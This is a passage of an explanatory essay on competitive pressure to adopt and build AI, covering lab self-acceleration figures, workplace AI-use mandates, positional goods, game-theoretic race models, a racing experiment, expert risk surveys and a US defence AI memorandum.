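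The central bank may not always manage this. Fornaro and Wolf expect automation to raise inflation at first, because real wages have to fall to keep people in work and employers rarely cut pay, so prices have to rise instead. Later, interest rates may reach zero, leaving no room for further cuts. Falk and Tsoukalas have therefore identified a real incentive to automate too much, but whether it leads to a slump depends on policies outside their model. They also say the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough.

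### Laboratories that use their own AI

At an AI laboratory, the race to use AI is largely the same as the race to build it, because researchers use the current model to help build the next one, as Anthropic's researchers do with Claude.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly AI models improved on CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic accepts that public tests can't measure how much AI speeds up the company's research, so it also gives internal figures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people now struggle to review the code as fast as Claude writes it. The same limit left a software firm only 18 per cent faster when its programmers wrote code twice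 as fast.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work of building its next models, up from under 1 per cent in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it, so any errors those models made would affect the figure.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, reported that the company's agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each workday of a human researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also said it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. But according to Help Net Security's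 *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

These figures make both companies' own AI products look useful, and outsiders can check little of the data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's earlier claims in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It warned that staff surveys on this subject are hard to calibrate. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that research could speed up substantially before AI can do all of it, so the company's account might understate the change as easily as exaggerate it.

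If a lead in AI helps a laboratory extend that lead, moving first brings a large benefit, and by Fudenberg and Tirole's reasoning rivals find it harder to wait together. Anthropic has called for a global mechanism to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, with a way to verify that everyone complies. In an essay published alongside OpenAI's figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI still aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

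## When people must use AI to keep their place

People also compete with each other for jobs, promotions and university places, and some now use AI mainly because others do. Whether this leaves them better off depends on how much of the benefit remains once everyone has the tool.

### Positional goods

A positional good is one that loses value to its owner as others obtain it. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A growing economy can give every family a washing machine, but it can't give every family the house with the best view, or every graduate a better job than other graduates have.

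A seated concert shows how competition for such goods can go wrong. One person stands up to see better and blocks the view of the people behind her, so they stand too. Soon everyone is standing and sees about as well as they did sitting down, but their legs ache. Anyone who sits down alone loses sight of the stage.

Some goods are more positional than others, meaning that their value depends more on what other people have. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, asked readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most people choose the smaller house. But most prefer four weeks' holiday where others get six to two weeks where others get one. Frank concluded that people spend too much on houses and take too little leisure, much as two rival countries buy more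 weapons without becoming safer. He thought envy was only a small part of the cause, since an American family that spends less on housing than others in its area may have to send its children to a worse school.

Frank's critics doubt that people need much help to escape these contests. Mises Wire argues that spectators at a football game soon notice that standing doesn't improve their view, and get into the habit of staying seated. Kashdan and Klein also question Frank's assumption that leisure is much less positional than the things he wants to tax. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008), Frank replied to libertarians that the losers in these contests often bear large economic costs they can't easily avoid.

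### Ten applicants for one post

Suppose ten equally good people apply for one job, so each has a 10 per cent chance. An AI tool then makes any application twice as persuasive, and the chance of getting the job rises in proportion.

| Applicants using AI | Chance for each user | Chance for each non-user |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| One | 18% | 9% |
| Nine | 10.5% | 5% |
| All ten | 10% | – |

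The first applicant to use the tool nearly doubles her chances. Once all ten use it, their chances are the same as before anyone did, and if the tool costs $20, they have spent $200 between them. Anyone who then stops using it cuts her chances to 5 per cent.

Real applicants differ in ability, and AI can change their chances of being hired by making them harder to tell apart. Tailoring an application used to take effort, so employers could learn something about an applicant from how well it was done. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from Freelancer.com to simulate a market in which AI had made written applications useless as evidence of ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often than before, and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. For a worker in the most able fifth, a 20 per cent chance of being hired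 would fall to about 16 per cent.

The simulation is an extreme case, but employers have already begun to give less weight to what applicants write. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for cover letters. The correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52 per cent. Employers relied more on work histories, which probably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

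### The older debate about enhancement

Philosophers discussed this problem before language models existed, mostly in connection with drugs. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, noted that on some campuses it was no longer unusual for students to prepare for exams with Ritalin, a medicine for attention disorders. If thinking better were a purely positional good, each student's gain would be an equal loss to the others, and the money and effort spent on it would be wasted.

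But they argued that most mental abilities also have intrinsic benefits, which don't depend on other people lacking those abilities. Someone with a good memory can enjoy it even if all her friends have one too. Other people can also gain from her abilities, for example if she uses them to find a cure for a disease.

They still accepted that competition could make a voluntary enhancement hard to avoid. If passengers preferred airlines whose crews took drugs to stay alert, a pilot who declined them would have fewer employers to choose from. Eventually some jobs might be open only to people who took the drugs.

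Bostrom and Sandberg compared this pressure to the pressure to read. People once got by without reading, but states now make children learn, and adults who can't read are shut out of much of modern life. Hardly anyone thinks this is unfair to people who would rather not read. Bostrom and Sandberg expected that support for people who refused an enhancement might likewise shrink as it became accepted and affordable.

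The comparison with literacy shows that pressure to adopt something isn't always wrong. But reading becomes more useful as more people learn it, since a letter is useful only if the recipient can read it. Governments also taught it in free schools. A worker can still read after she changes jobs, but she may lose her AI tools when her employer stops paying for them. Literacy is therefore a good precedent for AI that helps people do better work, but not for AI that helps them look better than other applicants.

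### Which gains remain

To separate the two kinds of benefit, we can compare a world in which everyone uses a tool with one in which nobody does. Let *v* be the benefit to each person that remains when everyone has the tool, *p* what she would lose in rank by going without it, and *c* its cost to her, including any learning she misses. She uses the tool if

*v* + *p* > *c*

but the group is better off only if *v* > *c*. When *c* lies between *v* and *v* + *p*, everyone uses the tool and everyone would prefer that nobody did.

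Suppose a student saves three hours by letting AI draft her essay, but the learning she misses is worth five hours to her. Without AI she would slip down the class ranking, and she would give up four hours to prevent that. She uses AI, because 3 + 4 is more than 5. If all her classmates do the same, the ranking stays as it was and every student is two hours worse off.

| Use of AI | What remains when everyone does it | What cancels out |
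|---|---|---|
| A tutor that explains a proof | Understanding | A higher place in the class |
| An essay written by AI | Time saved, less any lost learning | A higher grade, if teachers grade by rank |
| A report finished sooner | Faster service for the customer | A better chance of the one promotion |
| A tailored job application | Time saved | Better odds of getting the post |
| A high score on a usage dashboard | Almost nothing | Standing with the manager |

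Workers who use AI may not keep the lasting gain from it. Duncan Trevithick, a marketing worker in Spain, told the BBC that once AI makes him more productive, his company can expect the same output from then on without giving him more time off or much more pay. Customers or shareholders could benefit from his work while he only keeps his job. iDNES.cz's *AI začíná rozhodovat také o povýšení. Firmy sledují, kdo ji skutečně používá*, a Czech account of the BBC's report, adds that he worries employers may be judging people on how well they help to make themselves redundant.

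### Students

Some students use AI to keep up. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at an elite college, one student had noticed that classmates who used it were getting better grades. Another feared being "at a disadvantage if I wasn't also using it". Other reasons were more common. Nearly 25 per cent of responses mentioned saving time, and about 12 per cent described AI as a tutor for when other help was unavailable. Students can still get both benefits when the whole class uses AI.

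Students may also use AI reluctantly without competing with anyone. In *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026), about half the students interviewed said time pressure affected how they used AI. They had around three weeks for an essay that most said took a couple of days, but many had put it off or had other work. Some felt afterwards that they had missed a chance to learn or the enjoyment of solving the problem themselves. A later deadline might not have helped those who procrastinated, and an agreement with their classmates wouldn't have either.

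Students who avoid AI can lose help from their classmates, even if nobody grades them against each other. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) describes students who asked classmates for help and received a chatbot's answer, or a suggestion to ask the chatbot. As more of the class turns to AI, a student who doesn't use it has fewer people to study with.

### Pressure at work

Surveys find that many workers feel pressure to use AI, though few include questions about where that pressure comes from. Half the employees in the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) were concerned about being left behind if they didn't use AI. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), by SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, 45 per cent of entry-level and early-career workers reported pressure to use it. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and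 show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) describes people who use it even when it slows them down.

In another poll, reported in HCAMag's *Many workers fear AI dependency more than job loss*, 74 per cent of 1,000 full-time American workers worried more about becoming too dependent on AI than about falling behind in adopting it. A worker with that worry can still use AI every day, because dependence might harm her in ten years, whereas a bad review could keep her from being promoted this year.

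Some employers explicitly link AI use to promotion. In early 2026 the consulting firm Accenture began tracking some senior staff's weekly logins to its AI tools. The Decoder quotes an internal email that called use of the tools "a visible input to talent discussions". Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, defended the policy in public (Rogelberg, 2026, *If you want to get promoted, you’ve got to do the things*). The policy exempts staff in 12 European countries and those on US federal contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that the accounting firm KPMG now covers AI use in annual reviews. Pressure can also arise without a rule. A senior employee of an American consultancy told the BBC that nobody there had to use AI, but that people who didn't visibly use it were promoted more slowly.

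Once managers count AI use, employees benefit from using more of it than their colleagues. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked the top 250 AI users among more than 85,000 colleagues, with titles such as "Token Legend". Engineers told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that many developers ran agents that consumed huge numbers of tokens and produced little. In September 2026 Meta dropped AI use from its guidance on performance reviews, although a spokesperson said that labels such as "AI Native" had never counted in evaluations (Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment*). Gizmodo reports that some staff were relieved not to have to use AI constantly. About two dozen employees have sued Meta, claiming that its layoffs in May penalised people on medical or parental leave, who could not build up AI usage. Meta denies this (Drecksler,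 2026). Duolingo, which had announced an AI-first policy in 2025, has also stopped including AI use in performance reviews.

The best evidence of how much AI use is wasted when employers count it comes from a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that many more people tried the assistant after the rule came in, so the pressure overcame some initial reluctance. But 31 per cent of queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work, and many employees stopped almost exactly at 200.

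The company then lowered the target to 100, in some branches before others, which let the researchers compare branches. Queries fell by 30 per cent, and about nine-tenths of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 per cent. The study covered only one company and did not test the effect of having no target.

### People who hide their use

In the Melbourne survey, 57 per cent of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own. But ITPro's *Faking it* reports that in a survey of 1,000 American workers by the software company Visier, 48 per cent admitted exaggerating how much they used AI or how skilled they were with it.

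Showing AI use and hiding it can both make sense, depending on who is watching. A manager with a dashboard rewards visible use, but colleagues may think less of it. In an experiment by the software company Atlassian, 961 American office workers judged identical work and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if she had disclosed using AI. HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’* reports that a third of more than 1,500 British workers did not tell bosses or senior colleagues that they used AI, and about a quarter thought co-workers would question their ability if they did admit it.

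Nicole Gillespie, a co-author of the Melbourne study, told HR Grapevine (2025) that people also hide their AI use where employers prohibit it, because they feel pressure to use it "just to keep up". Some teachers hide their use too. In *The New Calculator?* (2025), 7 of 11 university educators did not speak openly about it because they feared what colleagues would think, whereas half of the 26 students discussed theirs freely.

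When people can hide their use of AI, it is harder for them to agree to use less of it. Football spectators can develop a habit of sitting because they can see who is standing. If a class agreed to write its essays without AI, the students could not see who had kept the agreement, and each would have reason to suspect the others.

Exaggerating AI use causes a different problem, because people's beliefs about what is normal affect their choices. In an online experiment from *Would I regret being different?* (2025), participants felt more regret after choosing AI, but less so when the researchers presented AI use as the norm. If nearly half the people in an office overstate how much they use AI, the rest may adopt it to match colleagues who use it less than they claim.

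### Brain-computer interfaces and soldiers

A worker can stop using a chatbot she dislikes, though by then she may have lost some of the skills it replaced. A brain implant is much harder to give up. Brain-computer interfaces turn brain signals into commands for a computer, and some also send signals back. Some are worn on the scalp and are easy to remove, but others are implanted surgically.

Bostrom and Sandberg suggested that people may object to such devices mainly because they are new, and IEET's *Smart Policy* expects the devices to become normal with experience. But familiarity doesn't make an operation reversible, and a patient can come to depend on a company that may not last. Around 2020 the American firm Second Sight ran short of money and stopped supporting the retinal implants it had sold to blind people, leaving them with devices that nobody would repair.

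Consent means little unless a person understands the risks, can refuse without a heavy penalty, and can change her mind. Competition raises the penalty for refusing. In the terms used above, people accept a larger *c* when *p* is larger, and here *c* includes the risk of brain surgery. If everyone in a profession had the implant, nobody would gain rank from it, but all of them would still have had the operation.

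Soldiers have even less freedom to refuse, because their employer can give them orders. From 1998 the US armed forces ordered troops to take an anthrax vaccine and punished some who refused. An army could make implants voluntary, but if it then gave volunteers the postings that lead to promotion, a soldier who used her right to refuse would lose much of her career.

In Wavell Room's *Military Human Augmentation*, two British army surgeons, Kirsty Milne and Neil Eisenstein, list questions the law has not settled. British doctors must discuss risks and alternatives with each patient, but it is unclear which safeguards apply if an augmentation treats no illness. It is also unclear whether the soldier or the army owns the device, who is liable if it does harm, and who has to remove it when it becomes obsolete or the soldier no longer wants it. An enemy might also hack a connected implant or use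 its signals to find the wearer.

Milne and Eisenstein think these questions are not yet urgent. They found almost no human research on invasive augmentation and expect it to take many years, perhaps decades. They also doubt that it would bring much strategic advantage, although the British and German planners had warned in 2021 that countries might have to take part. They argue that armies can get the same military effect by mass-producing uncrewed vehicles, at far lower cost and with less risk to their own people. If they are right, an army that fears falling behind has better options than operating on its soldiers. But their cost comparison mainly covers physical augmentation, and they believe that improving how soldiers think might matter more in war than improving what they can carry.

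## When a race does harm: models and experiments

A student who lets AI write her essays mostly harms herself, but a company or an army that rushes to use AI can also harm its rivals and bystanders. It may rush anyway because it fears its rivals will do so first. Simple models show when such a race leaves both sides worse off than if they had taken care, and when it doesn't.

### Two courier firms

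Take the two courier firms that can each spend a month testing an AI assistant before giving it to their drivers. If both run the trials, each makes a profit of 10. A firm that skips them changes the profits in three ways:

- It gains *b*, because the assistant starts saving it money a month earlier.
- It takes *g* in business from the other firm, but only if that firm is still running its trials.
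- It causes expected harm *h*, which is the size of the possible damage multiplied by its probability, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 60 counts as 6. The hurried firm bears a share *s* of this through lawsuits and repairs. The other firm bears the rest, because customers lose trust in all couriers and the city tightens its rules.

Suppose two firms each start with 10. A firm that hurries gains *b* = 2, takes *g* = 3 in business from a careful rival, and causes *h* = 6 in harm. It bears a share *s* = 1/3 of that harm, and its rival bears the rest. If only one firm hurries, it gains 5 and bears 2 of the harm, so it ends with 13. The careful firm loses 3 in business and bears 4 of the harm, so it ends with 3. If both hurry, neither takes business from the other. Each gains 2 but bears 2 in harm from its own haste and 4 from its rival's, so it ends with 6.

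Each firm gets 3 more by hurrying than by taking care, whatever the other does. It gets 13 instead of 10 if the other firm takes care, and 6 instead of 3 if the other firm hurries. So both hurry and get 6, although both could have had 10 by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

More generally, hurrying pays whatever the rival does if

*b* + *g* > *s* × *h*

and both firms end up worse off than if both had been careful if

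*b* < *h*

The business one firm takes from the other, *g*, affects only the first condition, because neither gains any when both hurry. The share *s* also affects only the first, because any harm that one firm escapes falls on the other. A race is harmful only if both conditions hold, so changing one number can be enough to prevent it.

| | Hurries alone | Both careful | Both hurry | Careful alone | What happens |
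|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 13 | 10 | 6 | 3 | Both hurry and lose by it |
| Each bears all its own harm (*s* = 1) | 9 | 10 | 6 | 7 | Both take care |
| Haste is worth more (*b* = 7) | 18 | 10 | 11 | 3 | Both hurry and gain by it |
| Lagging costs 3, leading gains nothing (*s* = ⅔) | 8 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Depends on trust |

If each firm bears all the harm from its own haste, hurrying gains it at most 5 and costs it 6, so both take care. But this protection fails if enough business is at stake. If *g* were 5 instead of 3, each firm would hurry again even though it paid for all its own accidents, and both would end with 6.

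If the assistant is much more useful, so that *b* is 7, both firms hurry and each end with 11, which is 1 more than if both had been careful. The race is then good for the firms, but it could still be bad for the city, because the model has so far left out pedestrians. If each firm's haste does more than 1 of harm to pedestrians, the pedestrians lose more than the firms gain.

In the last row, a firm that falls behind loses 3, perhaps because investors sell its shares, but the firm in front gains nothing from this. Each firm now does better to match its rival: if the rival takes care, taking care earns 10 rather than 8, and if the rival hurries, hurrying earns 6 rather than 5. A firm will take care if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. A false rumour that one firm has skipped its trials could therefore start a race that neither wanted. In the prisoner's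 dilemma, a firm would hurry even if it were certain that its rival would take care.

Falk and Tsoukalas's model of layoffs is close to the original numbers, since each firm gains by automating regardless of what the others do and ignores most of the resulting lost sales.

### Races to build AI

Most of the formal literature is about building AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

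1. Each team has a level of skill, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses how safely to work, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.
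5. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by taking risks to win. If two such teams know each other's skill and one is 0.3 more skilled, the leader can't safely choose a safety level of 0.5. The other team could then win by choosing just under 0.2, and it would prefer a 20 per cent chance of success to certain defeat. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, at which point its rival can't win even by taking no precautions. That leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If *e* were 0.5, the leader could keep its safety level at 0.6.

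A team in this model suffers fully from any disaster it causes, so its willingness to risk one comes from how much it hates to lose. The courier firms had the same problem when *g* was 5.

Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which the teams know different amounts about each other. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for some sample values:

| | Teams know nobody's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
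|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals (*e* = 1), skill varies widely (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two milder rivals (*e* = 0.5), skill varies widely (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five bitter rivals (*e* = 1), skill varies widely (*μ* = 2) | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two milder rivals (*e* = 0.5), skill varies little (*μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. So does a wider range of skill, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins. More teams usually raise the risk, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill varies a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

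Their most surprising result is that the race is always safest when no team knows its own skill or its rivals', since a team that doesn't know whether it is weak or has a close rival has less reason to take risks. But more information doesn't always add to the danger. In the last row of the table, two mild rivals are safer if they know each other's skill than if each knows only its own, because a leader that can see its lead gives up less safety to protect it.

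The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, but research involves luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a similar model, in which two states race to deploy a dangerous military technology. They varied how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. When their measure of this is 1, a state with a lead of 0.5 has a 62 per cent chance of winning, and when it is 10, the chance is 99 per cent. They suggest that a lead matters more when the technology is a new version of an existing one, and less when researchers have to search through many ideas for one that works.

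In one model of races between states, decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. Two states that know each other's capabilities run less risk than two that know only their own, except in highly decisive races, where the danger from close rivals outweighs the benefit.

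This substantially weakens the case for secrecy, because ignorance in real races is rarely as harmless as it is in the table. A government that can't see its rival's progress will still make assumptions about it, and may well assume the worst. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

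#### Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma

Some people who want the United States to race to AGI reason as if the original courier numbers applied, so that America does better by hurrying whatever China does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against Racing to AGI*. They argue that racing increases several risks, that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that one country's racing makes others more likely to race too.

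The last point most directly challenges the usual prisoner's dilemma reasoning, which treats the rival's choice as given. If American haste causes Chinese haste, the United States is choosing between both countries being careful and both hurrying, which in the courier example means 10 or 6. This holds only if China can see what the United States is doing and is willing to respond in kind.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers of a race to build AI far more capable than people: a rival could win, the race could start a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI. They say that China does not yet appear determined to enter such a race. If so, the two countries may be closer to the last row of the courier table, where the outcome depends on trust.

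### What changes when the contest is to use AI

Those who adopt AI carelessly usually bear a larger share of the harm they cause than those who build it carelessly. If a law firm's AI invents a precedent, the firm loses the case and perhaps the client. If a company builds a model that helps criminals hack hospitals, most of the victims will never have been its customers. Loss of control over a very powerful AI would affect everyone on Earth, so even a large company would bear only a tiny share of the harm.

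In the courier example, a firm that bears a third of the harm gains from haste if it can take any business at all from its rival, while a firm that bears all of the harm gains only if it can take more than 4.

Adoption also rarely has a single winner. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the first team to build a powerful AI takes the whole prize, whereas two accountancy firms can both save time with the same software. A firm that adopts six months late may lose some clients, but it can learn from the early adopter's mistakes and still get most of the benefit. This makes *b* large compared with *g* and makes a race more likely to leave the racers better off.

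But adopters cause harm in some cases where builders would not. In the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner puts the technology into use, so the loser's carelessness does no damage. When the loser can affect safety too, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence grows relative to the winner's. Safety then becomes a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it, and each side is tempted to leave it to the other. In a race to use AI, competitors who fall behind keep operating, so a courier firm in second place still has drivers on the road.

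Adopters also bear little of the harm when their decisions affect other people. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan because of a faulty AI loses a little interest income, while the customer may lose a house. So when an adopter's mistakes mainly hurt the adopter itself, as in its own accounts or stock control, a race to use AI is less likely to do harm than a race to build it. The difference is much smaller in lending, medicine or transport.

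### An experiment with paired players

These models assume that people work out their best move and make it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they play such a race for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished.

Each player took the role of a technology company and raced against one other player. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

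The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds and won under the 60 per cent maximum had a 30 per cent chance of losing it all. The loser faced no such risk. Han had used a similar assumption in an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which only companies that ignore safety risk a setback.

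All the harm therefore fell on the player who hurried, which makes the game closer to a race to use AI than to a race to build it. If both players had picked one option and kept to it, their average earnings in points would have been:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
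| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, hurrying is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two hurried players do slightly better than two careful ones, as in the courier race with *b* at 7. At 60 and 90 per cent, the best choice is to match the rival, so the outcome depends on trust. A maximum risk between about 13 and 51 per cent would have produced a prisoner's dilemma, but the experiment did not test that range.

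Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, which made playing Unsafe more tempting than it appears from the table. Against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move won the race by half a step. In a nine-round race, that move carried only a ninth of the maximum risk, or 10 per cent in the harshest version.

#### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk. One possible reason is that a single Unsafe move in nine rounds added 10 percentage points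 of risk in the 90 per cent version and about 7 in the 60 per cent version, a small difference compared with a prize of 100 points.

The researchers added the 10 per cent version later, after the first results had differed from what their model predicted. Players in this version chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This suggests that people respond to large differences in risk, but the comparison is weak. The researchers ran the three versions in different months, and 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent version were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant.

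They then looked for other patterns. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has less support. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. The estimates show the opposite pattern among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. Theory also suggests that the effect of falling behind varies. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that if the rivals are only moderately hostile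 or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state holds back from a risky technology until it catches up.

The evidence that players copied their rivals is better but also limited. In the analysis the researchers registered in advance, the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also warn that each move depends on everything both players did earlier, so the figures don't prove that one player's move caused the other's.

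The experiment also does not show that competition makes people less careful. Every player had a rival, so there was no group without one for comparison. Unsafe also earned more points in each round even without the prize, so players may have chosen it partly for those points. A better test would give some players the same payoffs and risks but no opponent.

### What experts expect

Surveys of experts can cover real companies and governments, but they record opinions, not behaviour. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk over three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can change their own.

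The experts rated 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush to develop, deploy and apply AI for advantage and so release unsafe systems. It scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and organisations did nothing new (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to 7 per cent.

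A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The financial loss is much easier to imagine within five years. The rating also covers both building AI and using it, so it can't show how dangerous the experts consider a race among adopters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats races as something that makes other risks worse, and for that reason the 16.6 per cent probably overlaps with the experts' figures for cyberattacks and weapons.

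The experts may also be unusually worried. Each rated only the risks in their own field, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other specialists. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record. Han and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had both written about the dangers of AI races before, are among the study's many co-authors.

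The ranking and the fall from 16.6 to 7 per cent are probably more informative than either number alone. The same people gave both figures, so general pessimism would raise both. They seem to think competition is among the most serious risks but also among those that ordinary precautions could reduce most. Saeri and colleagues add that risks with higher starting figures had more room to fall.

They explain the danger as a market failure, in which each company's pursuit of profit leaves society worse off. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears all the lost business, while the public gets most of the benefit. The experts rated AI users and the people affected by AI as the most vulnerable, and developers and governments as the most responsible for preventing harm. In the courier model, this corresponds to a small *s* for the companies that build AI.

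### How far the games apply to firms and states

Nobody has measured *b*, *g*, *s* and *h* for a real industry that is adopting AI. The models can show that a harmful race is possible and which facts would make it likely, but not how common such races are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the outcomes matters in their payoff table. Even the order is hard to establish, since a small change in how much business an early adopter takes can make careful firms rush.

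Firms have more reason to be careful than the players in the experiment. They can lose far more than £2, they have lawyers and insurers, and they often expect to compete for decades. A company that causes an accident may also have to compensate the victims, and so bear more of the harm itself.

But the person who decides may bear much less of the harm than her company does. A manager who rolls out an AI system early might get a bonus this year and have another job by the time it fails. Her own *s* could be close to zero even if the firm's is close to one. This may partly explain why so many of the chief executives IBM surveyed had invested in technologies before understanding their value.

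The experiment gives some support to the worry that a false rumour could start a race, since players seemed to respond more to their rivals' moves than to the level of risk. The players could see each other's last move, but a firm usually knows only what its competitors announce, and companies have reasons to exaggerate how much they use AI.

The two-player models fit states, particularly the United States and China, better than they fit most firms. No court can reliably make a state pay for the harm it causes another, secrecy is normal, and falling behind may threaten a country's security as well as its income. But a government faces the same rival for much longer than nine rounds. If each expects the other to copy it, hurrying today brings only a short lead before the rival hurries too.

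## Armed forces and the pressure to keep up

In January 2026 the United States government said openly that it would accept less reliable AI in return for speed. In an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told his staff to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables" and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

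Alignment usually means how reliably an AI does what its makers or users intend. Hegseth didn't define it or give any evidence for the comparison, but he turned it into orders:

- **New models.** The department must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- **Testing and approvals.** Hegseth listed testing, certification and security approvals among the "blockers" to remove. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in law.
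- **Measurement.** Officials must report every month on how fast seven priority projects deploy AI. Data on use and "mission impact" will largely decide which systems get money, and military exercises that make no real use of AI may lose funds.
- **Suppliers.** New AI contracts must allow "any lawful use".

The seven projects include a chatbot for three million staff and AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target. "Mission impact" could include mistakes, but the unclassified text doesn't require anyone to measure how often the systems are wrong or how often people notice. Use is much easier to count, but when the medical-device company set its staff a monthly target for it, they made many pointless queries.

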